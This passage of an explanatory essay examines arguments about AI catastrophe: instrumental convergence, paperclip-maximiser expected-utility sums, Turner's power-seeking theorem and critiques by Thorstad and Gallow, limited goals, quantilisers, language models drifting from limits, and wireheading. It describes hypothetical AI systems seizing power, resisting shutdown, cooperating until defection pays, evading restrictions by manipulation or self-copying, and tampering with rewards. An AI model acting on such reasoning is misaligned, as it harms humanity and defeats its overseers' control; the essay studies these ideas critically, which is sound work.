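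Now let the utility of n paperclips be n/(n + 10⁹). This function also rises with every extra paperclip, but it flattens out and never reaches 1. The safe plan scores exactly one half. A successful seizure scores almost 1, so the expected utility of trying is almost exactly p, and the machine prefers to try only if p exceeds about one half. Both machines prefer more paperclips to fewer and face the same two plans, but the probability of success they require before attempting seizure differs by a factor of 500 billion billion.

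A utility function that levels off is no guarantee of restraint, because it matters where it levels off. Replacing the 10⁹ in the formula with other numbers gives these results:

| Paperclips needed for a utility of one half | Utility of the safe plan | Seizure wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.999 | 99.9 per cent |
| 10⁹ | 0.5 | 50 per cent |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |

The machine chooses the safe plan only when that plan already gives it most of what it could ever get. This result also depends on a failed attempt leaving it with nothing. If it could make its billion paperclips first and be sure of keeping them, a later attempt could only raise its score, and any chance of success would be worth taking. So whether a machine that finds resources useful will seize them depends on the shape of its utility function, the odds of success and what it could lose, none of which the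 instrumental convergence thesis specifies.

### Overcoming resistance

For the third premise, Bostrom relies, in Danaher's summary, on a first-mover thesis that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. The makers of such a machine would presumably have put restrictions on it, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists ways round them. The machine could manipulate people or organisations into acting for it, make copies or successors that the restriction doesn't cover, hack or dismantle the barrier, or do something nobody had foreseen. Omohundro imagines designers who give a machine a sort of revulsion against altering its own code. The machine might respond by building a second machine to run the altered version.

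These are reasons to think that any fixed barrier fails against a sufficiently capable machine, but they don't show how capable a real one would be. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent that can optimise without limit and take no position on whether anyone could build it. Bostrom also concedes that nobody yet understands how a superintelligence should act if it suspects that others like it exist. Competent opponents would lower p in the example above and probably shrink the prize, which could deter the machine whose utility levels off but would be unlikely to deter the one with linear utility.

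A machine can also wait for a better opportunity to act. If waiting a year would raise p from one in a thousand to one in ten, the linear maximiser expects a hundred times as many paperclips from waiting, so until then it does best to run the factory and cooperate. Bostrom concludes that a record of cooperation proves little if the machine cooperates only because doing so currently serves its goal. Its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better by destroying humanity.

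### Why people would be in the way

People often sum up the fourth premise with Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates you nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. People would be a very poor source of paperclips, since a human body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. All eight billion people together contain some 32,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in about ten minutes. A linear maximiser would still take the iron eventually, because it places no value on leaving the iron where it is.

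The more serious part of the premise is that people depend on farmland, clean air, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, none of which a planet given over to paperclip factories would provide. Bostrom also remarks in a footnote that humans may be threats to such a machine and are certainly physical resources. Even a machine that got all its metal from asteroids would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a competitor. But it might not need to kill them to do this, and it would have a reason to keep them alive while it relied on human workers to keep its power stations running.

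*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) compares stories of this kind to pollution, where one party gets the benefit and others bear the harm. It proposes market mechanisms that charge each agent for the harm it does to the rest, so that the agent takes that harm into account when it decides what to do. This works with human polluters because the state is stronger than the factory owner. A machine that could overcome human resistance could also refuse to pay, so the remedy works only while the third premise is false.

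### The power-seeking theorem

The case for instrumental convergence long consisted of examples such as the chess robot. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a proof. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out their model in detail in order to criticise it.

In a toy example, a machine first chooses whether to stay on or let people switch it off. If it stays on, it can bring about any one of three lasting outcomes, A, B or C. If it goes off, the only outcome is O. Its reward depends only on the final outcome. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, O has the highest reward, so the machine does best to go off. In the other 18, A, B or C has the highest reward, so it does best to stay on. Three quarters of the possible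 reward functions therefore favour staying on, although none of them rewards survival itself.

Turner and colleagues generalise this. Suppose the possible futures opened up by one action include a copy of all those opened up by a second action, once the states are relabelled to match, and no other action leads to those states. Then, however heavily the machine discounts the future, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. "Most" in the theorem refers to this count of shuffles.

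Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best return an agent can get from there onwards, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the rewards in the toy case are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the three available when the machine is on averages 0.75, and the single one available when it is off averages 0.5, so the machine has more power switched on. Being off is an extreme case because it leads only to being off. They conjecture from their results, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

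### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, a philosopher, published his critique in June 2026. He argues that discussions of instrumental convergence run together claims of very different strength:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

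Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want some money but are content with a salary, and very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

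Even the claim about goal realisation may need more work. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) points out that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that the accounts philosophers have proposed support Bostrom's conclusion about the dangers of AI.

The bank example doesn't help against the paperclip maximiser, which has no other values to hold it back. Adding one might not help much either. Suppose its designers add a penalty worth a quadrillion (10¹⁵) paperclips for any attempt to seize power. If utility is linear and success would yield 10³⁰ paperclips, an attempt still has higher expected utility than not trying once the probability of success, p, exceeds about 10⁻¹⁵. To deter a machine with an even chance of success, the penalty would have to be about 5 × 10²⁹ paperclips. Thorstad calls this "rapid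 swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that feasible amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

He accepts that such an agent would be dangerous, but asks why anyone should expect to build one. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. He grants that designers misspecify rewards and that training sometimes instils the wrong goal, but argues that no known case comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects capable systems to understand what people value much better, and cites his own exchange with a language model in support.

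Part of the answer to Thorstad is that a single agent, rather than a wide range of them, might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a hundred teams independently built powerful machines, and each machine had a 1 per cent chance of an open-ended goal that outweighs everything else, the chance of at least one such machine would be about 63 per cent. Whether it could do much harm would depend on the others, which might help people to stop it. But if the first machine to become powerful could shut out all the later ones, as the first-mover thesis supposes, the relevant figure would be the 1 per cent chance that the first has that kind of goal.

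### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad has three complaints about the theorem itself, the first of which is about its relevance. Resistance to shutdown doesn't make a machine dangerous, though it does make a dangerous one harder to stop. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, doesn't make a machine dangerous either, because it is only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and a machine devoted to saving whales would seek it too.

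His next objection uses the counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where the machine can count sheep in various ways and which it can never leave. In the toy case, replacing O with five such outcomes would make eight in all. The highest reward would then fall on a Dreamland outcome in five eighths of the shuffles, so "most" reward functions would favour going to Dreamland. If that reasoning is sound, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger. If it isn't, presumably because a machine would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states isn't a good guide to what a machine would prefer.

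Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal anything about a real agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives to those two outcomes were swapped, he would become a robber, but he doesn't have his values by luck. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, yet he would be no likelier to commit one. Values come from upbringing or training, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither.

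Dreamland is the most damaging objection. A defender can answer it by considering only goals that concern the outside world, rather than the full range of reward functions. A machine that aims to make paperclips or cure cancer gains nothing by counting sheep, however many ways there are to count them. Its reason to stay on is then Omohundro's original one, which needs no theorem. This reply saves the paperclip story but narrows the claim from "almost any goal" to "almost any goal that requires continuing work in the world".

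Kovarik and colleagues, who were not writing about Thorstad, offer a more general defence. A model that could test the argument for extinction would have to include surroundings that the machine can take apart, people who depend on those surroundings to survive, and restrictions that the machine can tamper with from inside. A handful of abstract states has none of these, so the failure of a theorem about them is weak evidence about the danger, as its success would have been. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to be informative would be too complicated to solve. If so, the risk could be real but undetectable by present scientific methods.

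### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis on terms that look generous to Bostrom. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, grants that it has desires, and treats them as a random draw from all possible ones, to reflect the idea that an agent's goals can't be inferred from its intelligence. Gallow then asks which choices Sia would probably make if it were perfectly rational.

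Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to make it because it takes a long time and they might fail. If Sia's only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

Gallow proves that, in a single decision between two acts with different consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. This holds even if one act is making a cup of tea and the other is wiping out humanity. Gallow finds three biases that appear when there are more options or when one decision leads to another.

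The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results is valued at an average of their values, which tends to lie near the middle, so it is less often the best option than an act with only one possible result, whose value may be very high or very low. Gallow sees no reason why acquiring resources or technology would leave less to chance, and thinks that improving one's own mind may well leave more to chance.

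Sia also tends to preserve its desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if all three are equally likely to be the best, Sia keeps them two times out of three.

Finally, Sia leans towards acts that allow more choices later. If it is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one, nine times out of ten it will pass up the first prize because it prefers a later one. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a drive to survive. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same choice again if it survives. Most of the possible sequences of choices begin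 with roulette, so if Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to pull the trigger.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

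The best reply is that nobody would build Sia. Gallow draws the value of each possible world independently, so a world with a million paperclips could rank near the top for Sia and one with a million and one near the bottom. Values drawn this way usually follow no pattern, so it's unsurprising that extra steel doesn't help to satisfy them. The objectives people give machines usually count or measure something, such as games won, bottles filled or money earned, and similar outcomes get similar scores. Extra resources help with goals like these, so the convergence thesis is far more plausible for them than for Sia's.

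Gallow used random desires because Bostrom's argument was supposed to work even if nobody knew what the machine's goals would be. This reply appeals instead to the goals that people actually give machines, so its defenders have to defend a claim about what those goals will be like after training, how open-ended they will be and what else the machine will care about. Gallow and Thorstad both think the argument needs assumptions of this sort, and Gallow wants empirical research into which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

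## Whether a limited goal would be safe

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that replacing an open-ended goal with a limited one would not make the machine safe. Designers could ask for a million paperclips and no more, expecting the machine to build one factory, fill the order and stop. But a sensible agent is never completely certain of what it learns through its senses. It can't quite rule out that it has miscounted, that some paperclips are defective, or that its memory of making them is false. Checking again always makes success slightly more probable, and a goal that mentions only paperclips gives the machine no reason to stop checking.

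Bostrom called the result infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the universe into infrastructure for some goal and so prevents humanity from realising its potential. The goal itself can be harmless. In another of his examples, an AI is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2014. It converts the Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

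### What another count is worth

Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if at least a million good paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It has made them and is 99.9999 per cent sure of it, so stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. A vast recount, using a continent full of computers, would raise that to 0.9999999. The gain is less than one in a million, but a maximiser chooses the action with the higher expected utility, so it recounts. It would do the same for a gain a trillion times smaller, because its utility function doesn't count the resources the recount uses.

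Now suppose the designers subtract utility for the resources the machine uses, at 10⁻⁹ per machine-hour, and that a more modest recount takes 100 machine-hours and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount gains 9 × 10⁻⁷ and incurs a penalty of 10⁻⁷, so the machine goes ahead. A second would gain only 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than the penalty, so the machine stops. The penalty doesn't have to be set accurately. If it were a million times smaller, the machine would stop after seven recounts instead of one.

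The effect of a penalty on resource use depends heavily on which resources it covers. If the designers penalise the use of machine-hours but not land or water, the machine will save machine-hours and use land and water freely. If they penalise only the use of computers it runs itself, it can persuade somebody else to do the counting. The penalty is part of the proxy objective, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to it as to any other incomplete proxy.

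A limited goal by itself makes the machine more cautious. Once it has filled the order, it has at most a millionth of a unit of utility left to gain. If seizing the world's computers carried even a 1 in 100,000 risk that people would respond by melting down the paperclips, the expected loss would be ten times the largest possible gain. This risk doesn't arise in Bostrom's scenario because the machine is assumed to be too powerful already for anyone to resist.

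The machine is less safe while it is still working on the order. If there is a 10 per cent chance that people will cancel the order halfway through, the machine can raise its chance of finishing by up to 10 percentage points by making sure they can't.

### Settling for good enough

Bostrom also considers a target range, such as anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. The machine would then gain nothing from a large surplus, and falling a few short of a million wouldn't matter. But it couldn't be certain that its total was within the range, so it would still gain by checking.

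Designers could instead change how the machine chooses. Herbert Simon, an American economist, argued that people "satisfice", meaning that they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. A satisficing machine might stop searching as soon as it found a plan with a 95 per cent chance of producing the million paperclips. It would have no reason to seek greater certainty. However, many plans would meet that standard, and Bostrom points out that the first one the machine thinks of might be the plan a maximiser would have chosen. Danaher, in the IEET essay, admits to not knowing what to make of this, since Bostrom seems to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched it is.

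*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a machine with a limited goal might turn itself into a maximiser, because this is an easy way to reach almost any target if the machine can rewrite itself. One reader gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally is a satisficer, content with any choice that gives her an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and could expect nine, so Sally has to become one to meet her target.

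Outside such contrived cases, Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer might become a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If it can reach its target whether or not it becomes one, both options are acceptable to it, and something else must decide between them. Designers who want a safe satisficer therefore have to specify how it chooses between acceptable options, which may be as hard as specifying a safe goal.

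Armstrong's readers also noticed that "nine is enough" can mean two things. If the machine accepts any option with an *expected* total of at least nine paperclips, it would take a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. A machine whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would refuse that gamble, but it would still be a maximiser and so would keep recounting its paperclips.

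### Deadlines and side effects

A short time horizon makes investing in infrastructure less worthwhile than getting on with the job, according to *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. If a machine's goal counts only the paperclips it makes by Friday, it gains nothing from spending a month building factories. Gradual discounting gives weaker protection than a deadline. If a paperclip loses half its value with each day's delay, a plan that produces nothing for 30 days can still beat starting at once if its daily output afterwards is about a billion times higher, which factories that build more factories might achieve.

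A deadline rules out only plans that take too long to work. A machine fast enough to do great damage before the deadline could still have reason to do it, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid harm that came afterwards, such as a poisoned river. Deadlines also don't suit jobs that people want done for years, such as running a power grid.

Designers can penalise side effects by subtracting points for changes the machine makes to the rest of the world. If the penalty is heavy enough and covers every change people would object to, the machine will either do the job with little disruption or do nothing. But the changes are hard to measure. Bostrom warns that the machine will make bad trade-offs if its measure of impact differs from people's. For example, if impact were measured by the amount of matter moved, digging a canal would count as far worse than releasing a few grams of a deadly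 virus. A machine told to cure cancer would also have to change a great many lives, and a crude penalty would count those changes against it.

One member of the reading group wanted to cap the energy the machine could use, but admitted that the cap would "somehow" have to include all activity under the machine's control. Another argued that anyone who could specify "make ten paperclips" could also specify "without disturbing the world". That seems too optimistic, because the designers could check ten paperclips with a camera, but to check the rest of the world they would have to account for everything they might forget.

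Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, recommend giving a machine several separate objectives, including safety, instead of combining them into one score. They were answering DeepMind researchers who had suggested that general intelligence might emerge in a machine that earned one point for every round pebble it collected. Such a machine might learn to navigate to beaches, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. The DeepMind researchers presented this as a promising route to AI, but Vamplew and colleagues thought it strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser.

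A machine with separate objectives can detect when it lacks information about how people would trade one off against another. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, the machine can try to contact a responsible human, or safely shut down the line if nobody answers. Vamplew and colleagues concede that this may not work with a superintelligence, which might deceive its overseers.

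### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a machine called a quantiliser, which optimises only to a limited degree. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the idea, which Taylor presented at a conference the following year. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q, so if q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

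Discarding nine tenths of the probability and scaling up the rest makes each surviving action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, keeping a fraction q of the probability makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. This holds even if the designers haven't listed the possible harms. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would wreck the economy but scores higher than any other. A maximiser would always choose it, while a quantiliser would choose it once in 100,000 times if q is 0.1 and once in 10,000 times if q is 0.01.

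Quantilisation also offers an answer to Armstrong's point that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, because a quantiliser will seldom build one if people seldom do. This protection depends heavily on whose behaviour designers use as the starting point, since AI researchers build powerful optimisers as part of their work.

Taylor found that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound also weakens over a series of choices, because the factors for each choice multiply. With q at 0.1, each action can be up to ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. This leaves little protection against a disaster that takes ten slightly unusual steps.

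Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Carey divides true performance into the score the designers wrote down and a remainder they left out. If the remainder can only be a loss, and people's ordinary behaviour loses at most k on average, a quantiliser loses at most k/q. The guarantee fails if the remainder can also be a gain of any size. Ordinary behaviour might then look harmless on average because the great good some actions do offsets the great harm others do, and the quantiliser might select the harmful ones. In that case, plain imitation of people gives the best guarantee.

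Carey also tested the idea on three games with flawed scores. In one, the designers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned and fell over. Quantilisers did better at the intended task than the full optimiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

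Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the counting argument behind the power-seeking theorem to quantilisers. But his quantiliser starts from a distribution in which every option is equally likely, so the result has little bearing on one that starts from human behaviour.

There is no established way to build a quantiliser for open-ended tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion published by Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AI called training a quantiliser an open problem. The advocate preferred to give machines diminishing marginal utility, like the paperclip machine whose utility levels off.

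### Language models with limited goals

People usually state a language model's goals in words, so a limit may be only a sentence in the instructions. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would stay within limits over a long task. They ran each model ten times through each of four simple simulations, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current state, its past actions and a separate score for each objective, and returned one or two numbers.

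In one simulation, two language models each had to keep a single level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both mostly succeeded. When they had to control two independent levels, each with a target of 100, both sometimes drove one level far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of one resource by five units in most steps, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then, that resource's level was almost 11,000 above its target.

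In another simulation, the models divided ten units at each step between two objectives with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly but gave all ten units to the same objective from step 11 on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models' failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers, but the resemblance is only partial. At step 99 of the run with growing consumption, GPT-4o mini was earning a reward of 325 for consuming and a penalty of more than 100,000 for overshooting, and the simulation reported both. The model was drastically lowering its own score, whereas a paperclip maximiser does terrible things because they raise its score. The regular steps of five fit better with another explanation that Pihlakas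 and Kuriakose suggest, that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own recent answers. GPT-4o mini also didn't behave like a maximiser in the fourth simulation, where it tended to harvest too little of a renewable resource.

The experiment still shows that a model can follow a limit for dozens of steps and then abandon it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples without overall failure rates. Stronger models may also do better. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) also found that all the agents it tested drifted from their assigned goals under adversarial pressure, although stronger prompting about the goal made them more resistant.

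### How much depends on maximising

The scenario in which factories fill the universe depends heavily on strict maximising. Only an agent that puts the smallest gain in its objective above everything its designers left out would go that far, and a modest penalty for using resources could stop it if the penalty covered the right things. Bostrom allows for such exceptions and claims only that people will find it far easier to believe they have solved the problem than to solve it.

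A machine could do serious harm without being a strict maximiser if its target were large enough. At a gram each, a trillion paperclips would take a million tonnes of steel, which the world's steelworks produce in about five hours. A quintillion (10¹⁸) would take roughly six centuries of production. A satisficer told to make that many would stop eventually, but people would have lost their steel, and perhaps much else, long before then.

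All these remedies also assume that designers can give the machine the limit they chose. If Yudkowsky is right about training, a machine meant to stop at a million paperclips might end up with some other goal that has no limit.

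## The machine that stimulates human pleasure centres

Designers who saw the trouble with paperclips might tell a machine to make people happy instead. In the second classic scenario, the machine does this by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Limits that might restrain a paperclip machine could even encourage this solution. Suppose the designers ask only for an average happiness of 8 out of 10 and penalise the machine for every resource it uses. The penalty would favour implanting electrodes, which weigh a few grams each with their batteries, over building a society in which people flourish, which needs schools, hospitals and decades of work.

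The scenario assumes that an electric current in the right part of the brain produces pleasure. That idea comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s, but some neuroscientists now doubt that the experiments showed it.

### Rats, patients and buttons

James Olds, an American psychologist, made the discovery by accident. He had fixed an electrode in a rat's brain and was using a handheld button to give the animal quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered about an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that nobody verified this definitively.

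Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) cautiously called the effect "positive reinforcement", which need only mean that an animal repeats whatever brought the reward. Two years later Olds wrote of "pleasure centers", a much bolder description. Some of his rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a textbook illustration, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

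In the popular version of the story, the rats lose all interest in food and die. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a more recent experiment that ran a current through the same reward pathway for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The experimenters say this refutes the old idea that the current overrides the need to eat. It doesn't quite refute it, because the rats in the older studies had to choose between the lever and food, and these rats did not. But these rats are the closer parallel to the AI scenario, in which the machine would supply the current itself and could keep people fed.

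In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put similar electrodes into people. The best known is a young man identified in the records only as Patient B-19. He had a drug problem, and the military had expelled him for homosexual tendencies, which Heath also hoped to "cure". He pressed his stimulation button over 1,000 times a session, according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, and protested when Heath's team took it away. In the 1980s, a woman with a similar implant stimulated herself at home all day, neglecting her family and personal hygiene.

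The patients' reports are less clear evidence of overwhelming pleasure than such behaviour suggests. Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, found that patients stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. *Physical Control of the Mind*, a book by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who wore a stimulator for seventeen weeks and pressed one button, which stimulated the septal region, more than any other. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it.

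### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach re-examined these cases in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008). They distinguish two parts of reward: liking, the pleasure reaction itself, and wanting, a process that makes a thing attractive and compelling to pursue. The two usually occur together, but a person can want something intensely while neither liking it nor expecting to like it.

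Researchers can measure liking in rats because, as *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains, rodents and human infants make some of the same faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Electrodes that made rats eat more voraciously didn't make them show more signs of enjoying the food. Berridge and Kringelbach suspect something similar happened to B-19. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, but B-19 was never quoted as saying it felt nice. It aroused him and made him want to press again, but never brought him to orgasm. The woman who stimulated herself all day described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and extreme thirst.

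Pleasure seems harder to produce than craving. Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute wanting to a large, widespread system and liking to a smaller set of "hot spots". Each hot spot measures perhaps a cubic millimetre in a rat and, if the proportions hold, a cubic centimetre in a person. A machine would have no single pleasure centre to stimulate, because stimulating one hot spot increases pleasure only if it recruits the others, and suppressing one can cancel the effect (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2011).

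Electrodes may still be able to produce pleasure, as Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge. Two patients in the clinical report *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* described euphoria when doctors stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. One laughed and said he "could do this all day".

The distinction matters because a machine has to measure happiness. If it measured how eagerly people seek the current, it might fill the world with people like B-19, pressing for something they barely enjoy. That would be a failure even for someone who thinks only pleasure matters. A machine with a better definition of happiness would stimulate the hotspots. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start from the finding that these spots add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves.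 A superintelligence could apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains to apply it to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. The newer science therefore makes the task more complicated, but probably not too complicated for a superintelligence.

### Two meanings of wireheading

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction and became familiar through Larry Niven's stories. Niven's wireheads are addicts who run an electric current into the pleasure centre of the brain, and in *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) one of them starves to death with the wire plugged in. AI researchers borrowed the word for a machine that drives its own reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal is meant to track.

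In a small demonstration from *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), an agent modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal reasoner, searches a grid maze for a square that dispenses rewards. Another square lets the agent alter its own senses so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program can safely store, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six moves ahead, so it searches normally until this second square is within six moves, then goes straight to it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action earns the maximum reward.

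Aslanides designed the maze to make this point, so it shows what a reward maximiser does with such an opportunity but not how often real systems would get one. An older, unplanned case involved Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules to make discoveries. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, retells how Lenat would sometimes come in to find that Eurisko had spent the night doing nothing. It had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them. To prevent this, Lenat moved the evaluation code out of Eurisko's reach.

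A machine that has taken control of its reward signal might just be useless, as Eurisko sometimes was. But if its goal includes future reward, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching the signal off. In Bostrom's version, which Danaher recounts in the IEET essay, a machine is told to maximise its reward over time. It sets the signal to full strength and then takes every available resource to keep it there.

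In human wireheading, a machine whose objective is people's pleasure or happiness stimulates their pleasure centres directly. The usual remedy for machine wireheading doesn't prevent this. Muehlhauser and Helm expect advanced AI to have a utility function over states of the world, instead of a reward signal that it could hijack. Such a machine would evaluate a plan to tamper with its own sensors by the plan's effects on the world, and would normally reject it. But human brains are part of the world, so if the utility function assigns value to human pleasure, the machine has a strong reason to tamper with them.

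### From the humanoids to the bliss loop

*Superintelligence 12* lists Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) as an early case of an AI granting a wish perversely. The story appeared seven years before Olds and Milner's paper. Its robots, the humanoids, exist to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work, forbid any pastime that might cause an injury, and operate on the brains of people who are still unhappy. At the end, their inventor has had the operation and is cheerful, and the terrified main character assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy and doesn't need it.

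In 2001, Bill Hibbard published a proposal to build machines whose goal is human happiness, which he later expanded into a book. Yudkowsky first objected with the example of the tiny mannequins and later used smiling faces instead, in passages that Loosemore (2014) quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Suppose programmers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones and use its output as the machine's objective. The network may well put a microscopic picture of a smiley in the same category as a smiling person. Nobody would notice during development, because the machine couldn't yet build anything so small. Once it could, it would get the highest score by covering the galaxy with molecular smileys.

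More training pictures wouldn't necessarily help. Even a million wouldn't include a molecular smiley, so the data wouldn't determine how the network should classify one. And if programmers managed to exclude every miniature, the machine would do best by making as many full-sized smiling faces as its supply of matter allowed. Hibbard replied in 2006 that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face, an objection that has since become a separate dispute.

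Nobody survives in the smiley scenario, so it is closer to the paperclip maximiser than to wireheading. Other writers described machines that act on the brain. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer with the objective of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on an "intravenous dopamine drip". A literal drip would fail for two reasons. Dopamine in the bloodstream hardly enters the brain, and in Berridge and Kringelbach's account the brain's own dopamine drives wanting more than liking. A year later Muehlhauser suggested that a machine might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build and maintain a utopia for them as they are.

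Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) arranged such examples in a series in which each attempt to fix the goal also fails. He called the general problem perverse instantiation, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The series begins with the goal of making people smile and ends with electrodes that keep them on a permanent "bliss loop". The table adds two objectives that Muehlhauser and Helm consider, satisfying desires and reducing suffering, and one from Yudkowsky about the approval of the machine's own programmers.

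| Objective | What the designers picture | What would also score well |
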